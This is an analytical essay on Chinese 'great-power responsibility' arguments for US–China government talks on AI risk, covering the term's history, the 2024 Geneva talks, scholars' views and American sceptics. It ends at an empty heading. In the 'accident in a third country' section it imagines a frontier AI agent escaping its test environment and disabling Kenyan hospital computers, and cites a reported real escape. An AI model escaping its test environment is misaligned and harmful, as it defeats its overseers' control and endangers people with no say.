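# Great-power responsibility arguments for US–China talks on AI risk

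## Background: the US–China AI talks and the term "responsible major country"

China and the United States are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the strongest models on the market, Chinese companies build the best models that anyone can download, and both countries' armed forces use AI in aircraft, targeting and intelligence work. Since November 2023, with one long interruption, the two governments have tried to hold official talks on the dangers of AI. These dangers include its use by criminals and terrorists, its effects in a military crisis, and the possibility that people lose control of it.

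Chinese officials and scholars often justify US–China talks on AI risk by appealing to duty. Every state has ordinary obligations, such as keeping the treaties it signs. Special duties fall on only some states, because of their power, their part in causing a problem or their ability to solve it. The responsibility argument is that China and the United States must talk about AI risk because they have special duties as the two leading AI states. Its vocabulary predates the talks, as Chinese officials had been describing their country as a "responsible major country" since the late 1990s.

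### The Chinese terms

The Chinese phrase for "responsible major country" is 负责任大国 (*fuzeren daguo*). *Daguo* literally means "big country". The Foreign Ministry translates it as "major country", while scholars often prefer "great power", so "responsible major country" and "responsible great power" are the same term. *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century*, by Nordin and Smith, traces the history of the two characters in *zeren* (责任), the word for responsibility. *Ze* means duty and has associations with money and debt. *Ren* means to serve in a position, and it depicts a person beside a carrying pole with a load at each end. In this sense, responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Nordin and Smith also describe a less studied Chinese usage, in which responsibility is the virtue of bearing the burdens that come with living among other people.

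The related phrase 大国担当 (*daguo dandang*) is closer to the virtue of responsibility. *Dandang* means to take on a burden, and the whole phrase describes a major country's readiness to do so. President Xi Jinping combined the two expressions at the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. In the official English version, he describes China as demonstrating its "sense of duty as a responsible major country". His examples were China's part in reforming global governance and its cooperation with other countries against Covid-19.

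Chen Zhimin's *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy* sorts China's responsibilities into four sets. As a large developing country, China must look after the welfare of its own people. As a sovereign state, it must keep its treaties. As a great power, it has responsibilities that smaller states do not have, and as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it has a special responsibility for international peace. Chen's account of great-power duties relies on the international relations theorist Hedley Bull, who held that great powers should manage their relations with one another and use their superior strength to give some central direction to world affairs. US–China talks on AI would fit both parts of that description.

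Chinese officials usually say both that China is a responsible major country and that it opposes hegemony and will never seek it. In Chinese usage, hegemony (霸权, *baquan*) means a strong state's domination of others. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made both points in one passage in January 2024, calling China a responsible major country that had "resolutely opposed hegemonism and power politics". Decoding China's *Responsible*, an entry in a dictionary of official Chinese vocabulary, quotes the passage as typical. This position is awkward for the responsibility argument, because special duties for two states can look like a "G2", in which the United States and China would run world affairs as a pair.

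### How official use of the term grew

Under Mao Zedong, China presented itself as a revolutionary opponent of the international order. Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s, turned it towards economic growth and told its diplomats in the early 1990s to keep a low profile. Deng thought China's main responsibility to the world was to develop. As late as 2007, Chen notes, the ambassador Wu Jianmin was still arguing that China's first responsibility was to do well for itself.

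In 1995 President Bill Clinton asked for more, calling on China to become a responsible great power, as Hoo recounts in *China's Global Identity* (2018). Chen dates Beijing's adoption of the idea to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Currencies were collapsing across East Asia, and a Chinese devaluation would have put more pressure on neighbouring countries. Beijing did not devalue, and it made emergency loans to countries in trouble. Bowles and Wang, in *'Flowers and criticism'*, a study of Chinese currency policy, likewise interpret the decision not to devalue as Beijing's attempt to prove itself a responsible member of the international community.

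Other scholars give the same date, to within a year or two. Hoo writes that talk of the "responsible great power" expanded from 1997. *Strategy, identity construction, & China's quest for influence*, an academic study of how Chinese officials used the concept, begins with the mid- to late 1990s. By 2001 the scholar Xia Liping had published an article called "China: A Responsible Great Power" in an English-language journal.

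The Chinese term "responsible major country" predates a 2005 American speech that it is often thought to answer. Robert Zoellick, then US deputy secretary of state, gave the speech, *Whither China* (2005), to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 21 September. Zoellick argued that the United States had succeeded in bringing China into the international system and should now urge it to become a "responsible stakeholder" in that system. All countries use diplomacy to promote their interests, Zoellick said, but responsible stakeholders also recognize that the international system sustains their prosperity, so they work to sustain it. Zoellick asked China to act against intellectual property theft, explain its military spending, help rid the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons, and take some responsibility for ending the crisis in Sudan, where it bought oil.

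Chinese interpreters had considerable trouble with the word "stakeholder", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Robert Zoellick's Responsible Stakeholder Speech*. The speech nevertheless intensified a debate that Chinese scholars were already having. Hoo divides these scholars into internationalist, developmental and sceptical schools. Some Chinese elites suspected that Western calls for responsibility were meant to contain China's rise and overstretch its resources. In a 2019 review of *China's Global Identity*, Yongjin Zhang accepts that Zoellick became a reference point for all three schools, but argues that Hoo at times overstates the American role. Zhang also sees a problem in letting Washington judge China's conduct, because American governments never spelled out China's obligations and may consider irresponsible what Beijing considers responsible.

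Under Xi, Beijing has increasingly decided for itself what counts as responsible behaviour, a shift that the international relations scholar Rosemary Foot describes in *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State* (2018). Xi proposed "major country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics" in November 2014, according to Zhang Yunbi's China Daily article *China's sense of responsibility wins applause* (2024). In April 2025, for example, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China had taken countermeasures against American "trade bullying" as a responsible major power. Because officials have applied the phrase both to emergency loans and to trade retaliation, readers can't tell from it alone what China owes the world on AI.

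Nordin and Smith find two accounts of responsible conduct in the literature on China. In the first, Zoellick's, a responsible China upholds the existing international rules. In the second, it challenges unfair rules and promotes fairer ones. They argue that both accounts reduce responsibility to following rules and differ over which rules deserve to be followed. Few binding international rules covered AI when the two governments first agreed to discuss it, so what counted as a "responsible" policy was more open than usual.

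### The first official talks, 2023–2024

Xi and President Joe Biden reached that agreement on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. Each government then published its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout, and the two differed on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists government talks on AI among several areas of dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, was similarly reticent. It also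 warns that the new channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances" unless officials choose specific topics.

In the Chinese readout, Xi proposed five "pillars" for the relationship, the fourth of which was "jointly shouldering responsibilities as major countries". He argued that humanity's problems cannot be solved without cooperation between major countries, so China and the United States should lead by example and provide more public goods for the world. But he placed AI under the third pillar, mutually beneficial cooperation, alongside trade, agriculture and climate change. The readout thus contains the main elements of the responsibility argument without connecting them. In the American readout, Biden also spoke of responsibility, but in a narrower sense, saying that the world expected the two countries to manage their competition responsibly and keep it from becoming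 a conflict.

In January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that China and the United States, as major countries in AI technology and applications, needed to take on corresponding responsibilities for governing AI internationally. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published an English translation of the article, *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

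The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, then head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists six Chinese bodies that took part, including the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's list includes a defence ministry.

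Each side described its view of AI risks and its measures for governing them. The Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to be the main channel of global AI governance and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, as Global Times reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). US officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, judged the consensus "very limited". *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS in Singapore, is more generous and describes the meeting of mid-level officials as an important precedent, even though the participants had set low expectations.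 Both judgements are fair, because the meeting established little more than that the two governments could discuss AI risk in an official setting.

No second session followed. The two sides held no further formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. Xi and Biden did affirm in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, during President Donald Trump's visit to China, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

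### Who speaks in the Chinese discussion

Chinese statements about AI and responsibility come from people with very different levels of authority. Xi's words have the most, whether in a party congress report or a summit readout, and officials below him treat them as instructions. For example, according to the Chinese account of the Geneva talks, both delegations reaffirmed their commitment to carry out what the two presidents had agreed in San Francisco. The Foreign Ministry comes next. Its readouts and the speeches of its minister and ambassadors express government policy, so they are one-sided records of any meeting.

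State media need more careful reading, because a single article can mix official wording with opinion. After Geneva, Global Times, China Daily and the state broadcaster's CGTN report *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) all repeated the ministry's description of the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". The praise for China's sense of responsibility came from commentators instead. In Global Times, Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, credited China with a high level of responsibility. In China Daily, Zhang Yunbi's *China and US take measures to raise awareness on AI governance* (2024) attributed to "analysts" the view that the two governments were moving forward together in a responsible way. Such remarks show what editors are willing to print, but they do not commit the government. Closer attention is due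 to an article in People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, which described AI safety risks just before the May 2026 summit as a challenge that China and the United States share.

Most of the detailed argument comes from universities and research institutes. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the most visible. Others are Fudan University in Shanghai, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank. Concordia AI cautions that such experts do not express government policy, though they help shape domestic debate. Wang and Zhu's article of January 2024 therefore shows that the idea was circulating, not that Beijing had adopted it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, no longer speaks for the government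 but knows how it thinks.

Scholars of this kind also take part in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between academics, former officials and retired officers, who often report back to governments. Fu and John Allen, a retired US general, started one on AI and national security between CISS and Brookings in 2019. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, and held any in-person meetings in third countries. The teams also invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments. Much of the work was basic, such as defining words that the two sides used differently. A terminology group agreed on 25 terms but could not settle the difference between an autonomous system and an intelligent one.

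## The Chinese case that the two leading AI states have special duties

Xi made the responsibility argument himself on 24 September 2026, at his White House welcome ceremony. He called China and the United States leading nations in AI and said they had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". He said they also had to ensure that people always control the development of AI and that it serves their well-being. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) gives the speech in English. In 2023 Xi had placed AI and the responsibilities of major countries under separate headings, but in this speech he joined them. He also applied human control to the development of AI in general, whereas the 2024 nuclear statement applied it to one military decision.

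The Chinese text, Xinhua's *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), has no equivalent of "for good". Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop well and control well" (发展好、管控好), and *guankong* (管控) is a firmer word than "manage". His phrase for "leading nations in artificial intelligence" was 人工智能大国, which contains the same *daguo* as "responsible major country" and so connects AI to the older vocabulary of a *daguo*'s duties.

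The sentence comes in a passage on cooperation, between a request for fair treatment of Chinese companies and an offer to work together against drugs. Shortly before it, Xi said that US–China cooperation may not solve every problem in the world, but that many would be hard to solve without it. In the talks that followed, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he proposed continued dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and joint work against misuse. He also wanted the two sides to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about American technology controls.

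The Foreign Ministry had used similar language in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, Guo said that the two countries, "as two leading AI powers", need to work together on developing and governing AI for the common welfare of the international community. Guo did not explicitly call this a duty. On 9 September another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US technology by saying that both were major AI countries and should cooperate more, as Wan and Feng (2026) report in *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作*. Later that month Guo called talks with Washington an important path to beneficial AI worldwide, while still treating the United Nations as the main channel, according to Wallstreetcn's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*.

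None of these officials explained why leadership in AI should create a duty. Chinese scholars and former officials have said more.

### Fu Ying's essay

The fullest Chinese statement of this case is Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. Fu traces the claim to November 2019, when former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger came to Beijing for the New Economy Forum and asked to join its session on AI. Fu took part in the session with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By her account, she said the two countries led the world in AI and therefore had "significant governance responsibilities", and that worsening relations between them would weaken humanity's ability to deal with new technologies. She asked whether they would work together or use technology to harm each other. Kissinger thought the basic question was whether they were becoming true adversaries, and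 warned that if they diverged, they would compete across the whole world and divide it.

This is a recollection from an essay written in or after September 2025, since the essay mentions a Chinese safety framework from that month. If it is accurate, Fu was making the responsibility argument four years before the two governments agreed to talk about AI.

Much of the essay discusses *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and Fu takes up its comparison with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals that could destroy humanity, and they set up arms control and ways to verify it only after years of scholarly debate and negotiation. No comparable framework exists for AI or cyber weapons, and *The Age of AI* predicts that one will be harder to build. Making a nuclear weapon leaves physical traces, whereas programmers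 can write and run AI software on any networked computer. That is truer of small programs than of the largest models, which need enormous data centres. Kissinger and his co-authors therefore wanted the two countries to start talking at several levels, so that they would at least share a vocabulary and know each other's red lines.

Fu writes that China and the United States bear a significant responsibility because their choices will "profoundly influence the trajectory of technological development". If they fail to cooperate, she argues, both will suffer and "humanity will pay the price". This gives them a moral reason to cooperate, because their choices affect people elsewhere, and a prudential one, because they stand to lose themselves. She adds that major powers must not put narrow self-interest above the shared interests of humankind, and cites current US policies as an example of doing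 so. This makes hers an argument from duty, since it should hold even when a state has to give something up to cooperate.

The essay ends with a list of China's actions, from eight AI principles in 2019 to its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025. Fu presents them as signs of China's "sense of responsibility as a major country". Earlier she treated responsibility as an obligation that either country might fail to meet, but here she treats it as a virtue that China already has. This weakens her case, because Americans have little reason to discuss a shared standard with a government that has already judged that it meets the standard.

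### Duty and interest in other Chinese arguments

Sun Chenghao and Sun Yuhan also argue from duty in *Aiding one and all* (2024). Both are researchers at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu founded. They write that the Chinese and US governments "should shoulder more responsibilities" than technology companies and social organisations. They want the two governments to set an example on safety, discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents, and get their companies and laboratories to share what they learn about prevention. They also want both governments to help developing countries benefit from AI, because they say misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all mankind. That reason supports the safety work much better than the aid. Sun and Sun also appeal to interest, noting that the United States leads in chips and models while China has strengths in computer vision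 and industrial supply chains.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, described a duty that falls mainly on China. Xue told People's Daily in July 2026, in an interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), that China is taking on social responsibilities "commensurate with its technological development". Perhaps only China and the United States have the talent and computing power to build the largest models. Xue saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present, which made China's leadership "all the more important". This assumes that when two parties share a duty and one defaults, the other must do more, which philosophers disagree about. Even if the assumption is true, it makes US–China talks less necessary, because a responsible China could lead without them.

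Two other scholars argue from interest. In an interview in China Daily's *Seeking common ground for meaningful Sino-US dialogue* (2024), Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), said AI might affect the world order more deeply than nuclear weapons had. But Zheng based the case for dialogue on what each side could learn, and did not say that either country owed the talks to anyone. Zheng thought the United States was ahead in large models and China in supervising them, so Americans in particular should study Chinese regulation.

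Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. Xiao's main concern is a technical failure that looks like an attack. If an AI system took an unintended action in cyberspace, the affected government might have little time to find out whether it was deliberate, and might retaliate. Both governments would gain from having named officials to contact in an emergency. Xiao comes closest to asserting a duty in saying that the international community has "a strong interest" in cooperation between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), says that the international community has long looked to them to cooperate. An expectation is closer to an obligation than an interest is, but the Chinese version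 is a translation marked as for reference only.

Whether states cooperate from duty or interest affects how long their cooperation might last. In *China and Great Power Responsibility for Climate Change* (2019), Kopra draws on the political scientist Ian Hurd for three explanations of why states take part in international practices: they are coerced, they calculate that it serves their interests, or they believe the practice is right. Usually all three are present. Cooperation that rests mostly on calculation can end when the balance of power shifts, and in AI that could happen quickly. A government that expected to pull far ahead might decide that talks no longer served its interests, but any duty to talk would remain.

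However, appeals to self-interest may be better than appeals to duty at getting talks started. The international relations scholar Stephen Walt argues in his review *Special Responsibilities* (2013) that great powers seldom use their strength for philanthropy and are most likely to cooperate when they see a collective good as serving their own narrow interests. Xiao's article, written for American readers, is consistent with that view.

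### The argument in steps

In its strongest form, the argument from duty runs as follows.

1. China and the United States lead the world in AI.
2. The most advanced AI systems could do serious harm in any country.
3. A state has a special duty to help manage a danger if it is unusually able to reduce it, if it contributes unusually to it, if it exposes people in other states who have no say, or if no agreement could work without it.
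4. On AI, China and the United States meet these conditions more fully than other states do.
5. Neither can do its duty without talking to the other.
6. So China and the United States have a duty to talk to each other about AI risk.

Few people dispute that the United States and China lead in AI. After the Beijing summit Trump said that the AI race was "mostly the two of us", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "the two A.I. superpowers", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Scholars of AI governance use "middle powers" for advanced AI countries other than these two, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025), written by a group based mostly in Britain and the United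 States, calls cooperation between the two crucial for effective global governance. But that claim is about effectiveness rather than duty, and Trump concluded from the two countries' lead only that the United States should win.

The most useful work on how to argue from power to duty is *Special Responsibilities*, a book about the United States by Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark and four other scholars. In the chapter *The ethics of special responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) ask which claims to such responsibilities are justified, and find that the answer varies with the problem. A state may have a special responsibility for nuclear weapons and a different one, or none, for finance. Their general principle, which Walt quotes, assigns special responsibilities to the states and other actors that can do most for the people most vulnerable to a danger. They argue that the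 United States has an obligation on climate change because its emissions helped cause the problem, it has the means to act, and it can act without impoverishing its people.

They also hold that capability is not enough, since other states have to accept the role. In *Conclusion*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) reject the idea that "special responsibility" is just a euphemism for American power and connect it with legitimate, accountable authority. When other states accept the role, they give great powers special rights in return for managing common problems, as Falkner explains in an article from the London School of Economics. That exchange is awkward for China's government, which opposes hegemony.

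### How well each ground holds up

Xi and Xue both rely on ability to act. A strong swimmer, for example, has more reason than a weak one to go in after a drowning child. The principle is harder to apply to AI because a country that can build powerful models cannot necessarily make them safe, although its government can require tests and stop dangerous releases. Ability also comes in degrees. American companies build the strongest models, and countries that make advanced chips or do good safety research have some ability as well. Ability therefore supports giving more capable countries greater duties, with the United States having the greatest, but gives no reason to single out the top two. Beijing could also appeal to the condition about cost, because it still describes China as a developing country.

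Contribution to the risk is a stronger ground, but Chinese authors seldom use it, perhaps because it sounds like an admission of fault. In *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics*, Sienknecht and Vetterlein (2023) warn that arguments about contribution tend to become a search for a guilty party and to stall when nobody can identify one. Because the worst harms from AI would lie in the future, the claim has to be that the two countries are adding to a danger, before any damage occurs. That claim is hard to reject. Someone who stores explosives in a shared building has to secure them, however poor or weak that person is. American companies add to the danger by reaching new capabilities first, and Chinese companies do so by releasing strong models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Sienknecht and Vetterlein also describe a principle that those who benefit from an injustice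 have a responsibility to address it, and Chinese and American companies will probably take much of the profit from AI.

Most states have no say in what American and Chinese laboratories build, yet could suffer if something went wrong. Fu's remark that humanity will pay the price rests on this argument, which comes closest to the principle that Bukovansky and colleagues defend. It implies that China and the United States owe something to the people they put at risk. But it doesn't show that the two should talk mainly to each other, since Brazilians or Indonesians could reasonably ask to be heard as well.

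Exposed countries also have no one to complain to. In Sienknecht and Vetterlein's account, responsibility connects an actor, those affected by its conduct, and an authority that can judge it. No such authority exists for Washington and Beijing on AI. *Liberal internationalism, the practice of special responsibilities and evolving politics*, an article about the UN Security Council, treats responsibilities as the things for which others hold an actor accountable. By that definition, the two governments have so far only claimed a responsibility, or scholars have claimed one for them.

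The remaining ground is that any agreement would fail if either state stayed out. Kopra makes the same claim about climate change, where no global effort can succeed without China. For AI, this ground explains better than the others why the duty falls on exactly two countries. If many governments agreed to limit a dangerous kind of model but one of the two leaders didn't join, its companies could keep building such models, and the other leader would have a strong reason to abandon the limit.

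However, being indispensable to an agreement also gives a state bargaining power, which it can use to demand concessions. It creates a duty only if there is an independent reason to want the agreement, such as the danger to everyone else. Environmental politics suggests that states can leave a good argument for a duty unrecognised for decades. E-IR, an international relations website, sets out Kopra's case that great powers must lead on climate change because it can cause conflict and harms people around the world. Yet *The absence of great power responsibility in global environmental politics* finds that norms or institutions demanding such leadership are "notably absent", despite the subject's growing importance.

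The three grounds are most convincing together. China and the United States have a duty because people who have no say are in danger, they in particular should act because they are able to, and they must deal with each other because both are indispensable.

### A duty to talk or a duty of restraint

Xi's sentence about developing AI well and controlling it well could mean a duty to talk, to hold back, or both. Neither his White House speech nor Guo's answer in May mentions any model, weapon or practice that China would give up.

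The duty to talk follows from the two states being indispensable, but it demands little by itself. Two delegations can fulfil it by meeting, as they did in Geneva in 2024, without either changing its position. The duty is worth little unless it includes good faith, which would mean telling the other side about serious accidents, answering its questions and being willing to consider limits.

A state that contributes to the danger and exposes others to it has a duty of restraint, and it should take precautions now without waiting for talks. A government can take many precautions alone, such as testing its own companies' models, making them hard to steal and punishing companies that hide accidents. The usual objection, that restraint by one side achieves nothing if the other takes its place, is sometimes right. Xue worries about AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves without human engineers,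 and says the world must avoid that stage, which one country could not ensure alone.

So the premise that neither country can do its duty without the other is only partly true. It holds for limits that would collapse if one side ignored them, and the two governments have a duty to talk about those. Each has a duty to act at home on everything else, whatever the state of relations. Fu could reply that China has done so, and she lists its rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and the labelling of AI-made content. Such rules are the right kind of evidence, and an offer of talks cannot replace them, though whether the rules deal with the most serious risks is a separate question.

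### Why states and not companies

Companies build the models and understand them best, so developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would seem to have heavier duties than either government if duties depend on ability and contribution. Bukovansky and colleagues allow for this by asking about the responsibilities of "particular states or other actors". Sienknecht and Vetterlein report a similar argument that some multinational corporations have more capital than some states and so may be better placed to tackle certain problems. They also report the political theorist David Karp's objection that only agents that are public in the relevant sense should be assigned responsibility for human rights.

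Sun and Sun give little reason for their claim that governments should do more than companies. Xue provides one, arguing that society cannot let the developers of large models push it along "with no say in where they lead". Companies also lack the power to pass laws, make their competitors obey a limit or sign a treaty. The claim that an agreement would fail without China and the United States is about these powers, so it applies to the two governments and not to their companies.

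Companies still have duties, and a large part of each government's duty is to make sure companies fulfil them. Officials will also need companies' help. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to decide. Diplomats without access to that knowledge could agree on little of technical value.

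### An example: an accident in a third country

Suppose an American company is testing a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, as an autonomous agent. The agent escapes the test environment and disables computers in several Kenyan hospitals. Such an escape is plausible. Xiao mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

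International law might give Kenya little help. Barral explains in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Justice* that a state is responsible in the strict legal sense if it violates an international obligation, the wrongful act is attributable to it, and the violation causes loss to the party it owed that obligation. Here a private company caused the damage by accident. Kenya could say that Washington should have supervised the company, but it would need to point to an international rule that required this. Sienknecht and Vetterlein call this kind of situation structural responsibility, where it is clear who harmed whom but the rules are missing. Before the accident, when even the victim was unknown, they would have called it discursive responsibility, where people are still arguing over who should do what.

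The moral grounds give Kenya more, and they give different answers about China.

| Ground | The United States owes | China owes | The company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | Kenya: help in restoring the hospitals | Kenya: the same help, where Chinese experts or models would make a difference | Kenya: immediate technical help, because it knows the model best |
| Contribution to the risk | Kenya: compensation, if weak oversight made the accident likelier. All states: better oversight | Kenya: nothing for this accident. All states: care with Chinese models | Kenya: compensation. All states: no further tests until it has fixed the fault |
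| Effects on states that have no say | Kenya: a prompt warning, an explanation and a hearing when it writes new rules | Kenya and others: the same openness about risky tests in China | Kenya: a full account of what happened |
| Failure of any agreement without either state | China and all other states: serious talks on preventing and reporting such accidents | The United States and all other states: the same talks | Its own government: the information that officials need for the talks |

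China did nothing wrong here, and its duty to Kenya is to help if it can. It still has to join talks about future accidents, because testing rules that left out Chinese laboratories would not protect Kenya from accidents there. Kenya's most urgent claims, for repairs, compensation and an explanation, do not depend on US–China talks.

The talks would matter sooner if the agent had passed through Chinese servers on its way to Kenya. American officials might then suspect a Chinese attack, and Chinese officials might suspect that the United States was using an accident as cover. A contact point like the one Xiao proposes would let the Americans quickly say what had escaped and from where.

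If criminals had instead downloaded an open Chinese model and used it against the same hospitals, they would bear most of the blame. But the Chinese developer could not withdraw the model, and the Chinese government would have to explain why it had allowed the release. The United States would owe Kenya help but not compensation. The duty to make amends would fall on China instead of the United States, and both countries would still have the same duty to talk.

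## The sceptics' case, in Washington and in Beijing

Sceptics in both capitals doubt the other government's reasons for talking about responsibility, though few dispute that advanced AI is dangerous or that the United States and China lead in it. Critics in Washington think the language gives China status and bargaining power while committing it to very little. Critics in Beijing have long suspected that foreigners invoke China's responsibility in order to shift burdens onto it.

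### The claim to equal rank

The claim that two states have special duties because they lead in AI implies that they are the top two. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, believes that Beijing wants this recognition. In *AI Safety* (2026), published with Rostoum and other colleagues three days before the September summit, Lewis said that Xi wanted to "reassert China's status as a peer to the US" and to extract concessions from Trump while giving up as little as possible.

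Some Chinese writing supports this reading. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations arguing that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective framework. This claim leaves out the European Union, which has its own AI law, and Britain, which hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023.

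American officials, too, are inconsistent about how the two countries rank. In May, Bessent spoke of two AI superpowers but called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world", Semafor reported. Calling both countries superpowers still grants much of the status that Lewis says Xi wants.

However, the responsibility argument doesn't need the two countries to be equal. If duties grow with ability, China's claim to be a leader adds to its duties. A wish for status can also improve a government's conduct. Beijing's refusal to devalue its currency in the Asian financial crisis was partly a bid for recognition, but its neighbours still benefited. The objection is more serious if Beijing wants only recognition, because a summit would then be enough and no work on AI would have to follow.

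### Responsibility and chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get more of this technology and close the gap with the United States.

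McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. McGuire writes that Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives a similar account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Both accounts are American, but the Chinese government also mentioned the complaint in its summary. The Americans also raised concerns about China's "misuse of AI", according to the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024).

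Defenders of the Chinese protest treated objecting to American restrictions as responsible behaviour in itself. Li Haidong, the professor who praised China's sense of responsibility after Geneva, told Global Times that China knew AI could benefit everyone only if relations were stable, and that its delegates had therefore pointed out improper American actions.

Fu makes a similar connection in her essay, faulting American policy for narrow self-interest and objecting to "continuous restrictions designed to impede China's technological development". In June 2026 People's Daily Online (2026) published an English-language article that quoted the Tsinghua scholar Chen Qi as saying the two countries bear a "greater responsibility" to ensure that AI is for good, and that also accused Washington of "wantonly setting up technological barriers". A reader who accepts the duty might easily conclude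 that the first step is for the United States to drop its controls.

That conclusion does not follow, because the two governments could report accidents to each other and compare safety tests without the United States selling China any chips. More chips would help Chinese companies build stronger models, which might or might not be safer. A duty to spread the benefits of AI could count against the export controls, but that duty is separate from the duty to manage AI's dangers.

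Still, a self-interested motive doesn't show that the duty is unreal. Zoellick's 2005 call for responsibility also came with a list of things Washington wanted. McGuire's own proposal relies on leverage too, since it would tighten chip controls to make Beijing negotiate.

Newer evidence about what Beijing wants is mixed. After the May 2026 summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) infers that easing them is no longer a top priority for Beijing, which had itself recently been restricting imports of American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) likewise attributes the omission partly to China's progress towards making its own technology. These reports weaken McGuire's account but do not refute it, because officials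 could still raise the controls in later talks. In July, according to Asia Times, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, listed the easing of export controls among the issues that China "truly cares about".

Singer would reject any deal that exchanged chips for promises about safety, but still thinks the talks are worth holding. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls off the agenda, along with open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, by contrast, regards the controls as "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return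 for a safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory. If Mallaby is right, China's demand is a bargaining term, and Washington has to decide whether the pact is worth the concession.

### How little the words commit anyone to

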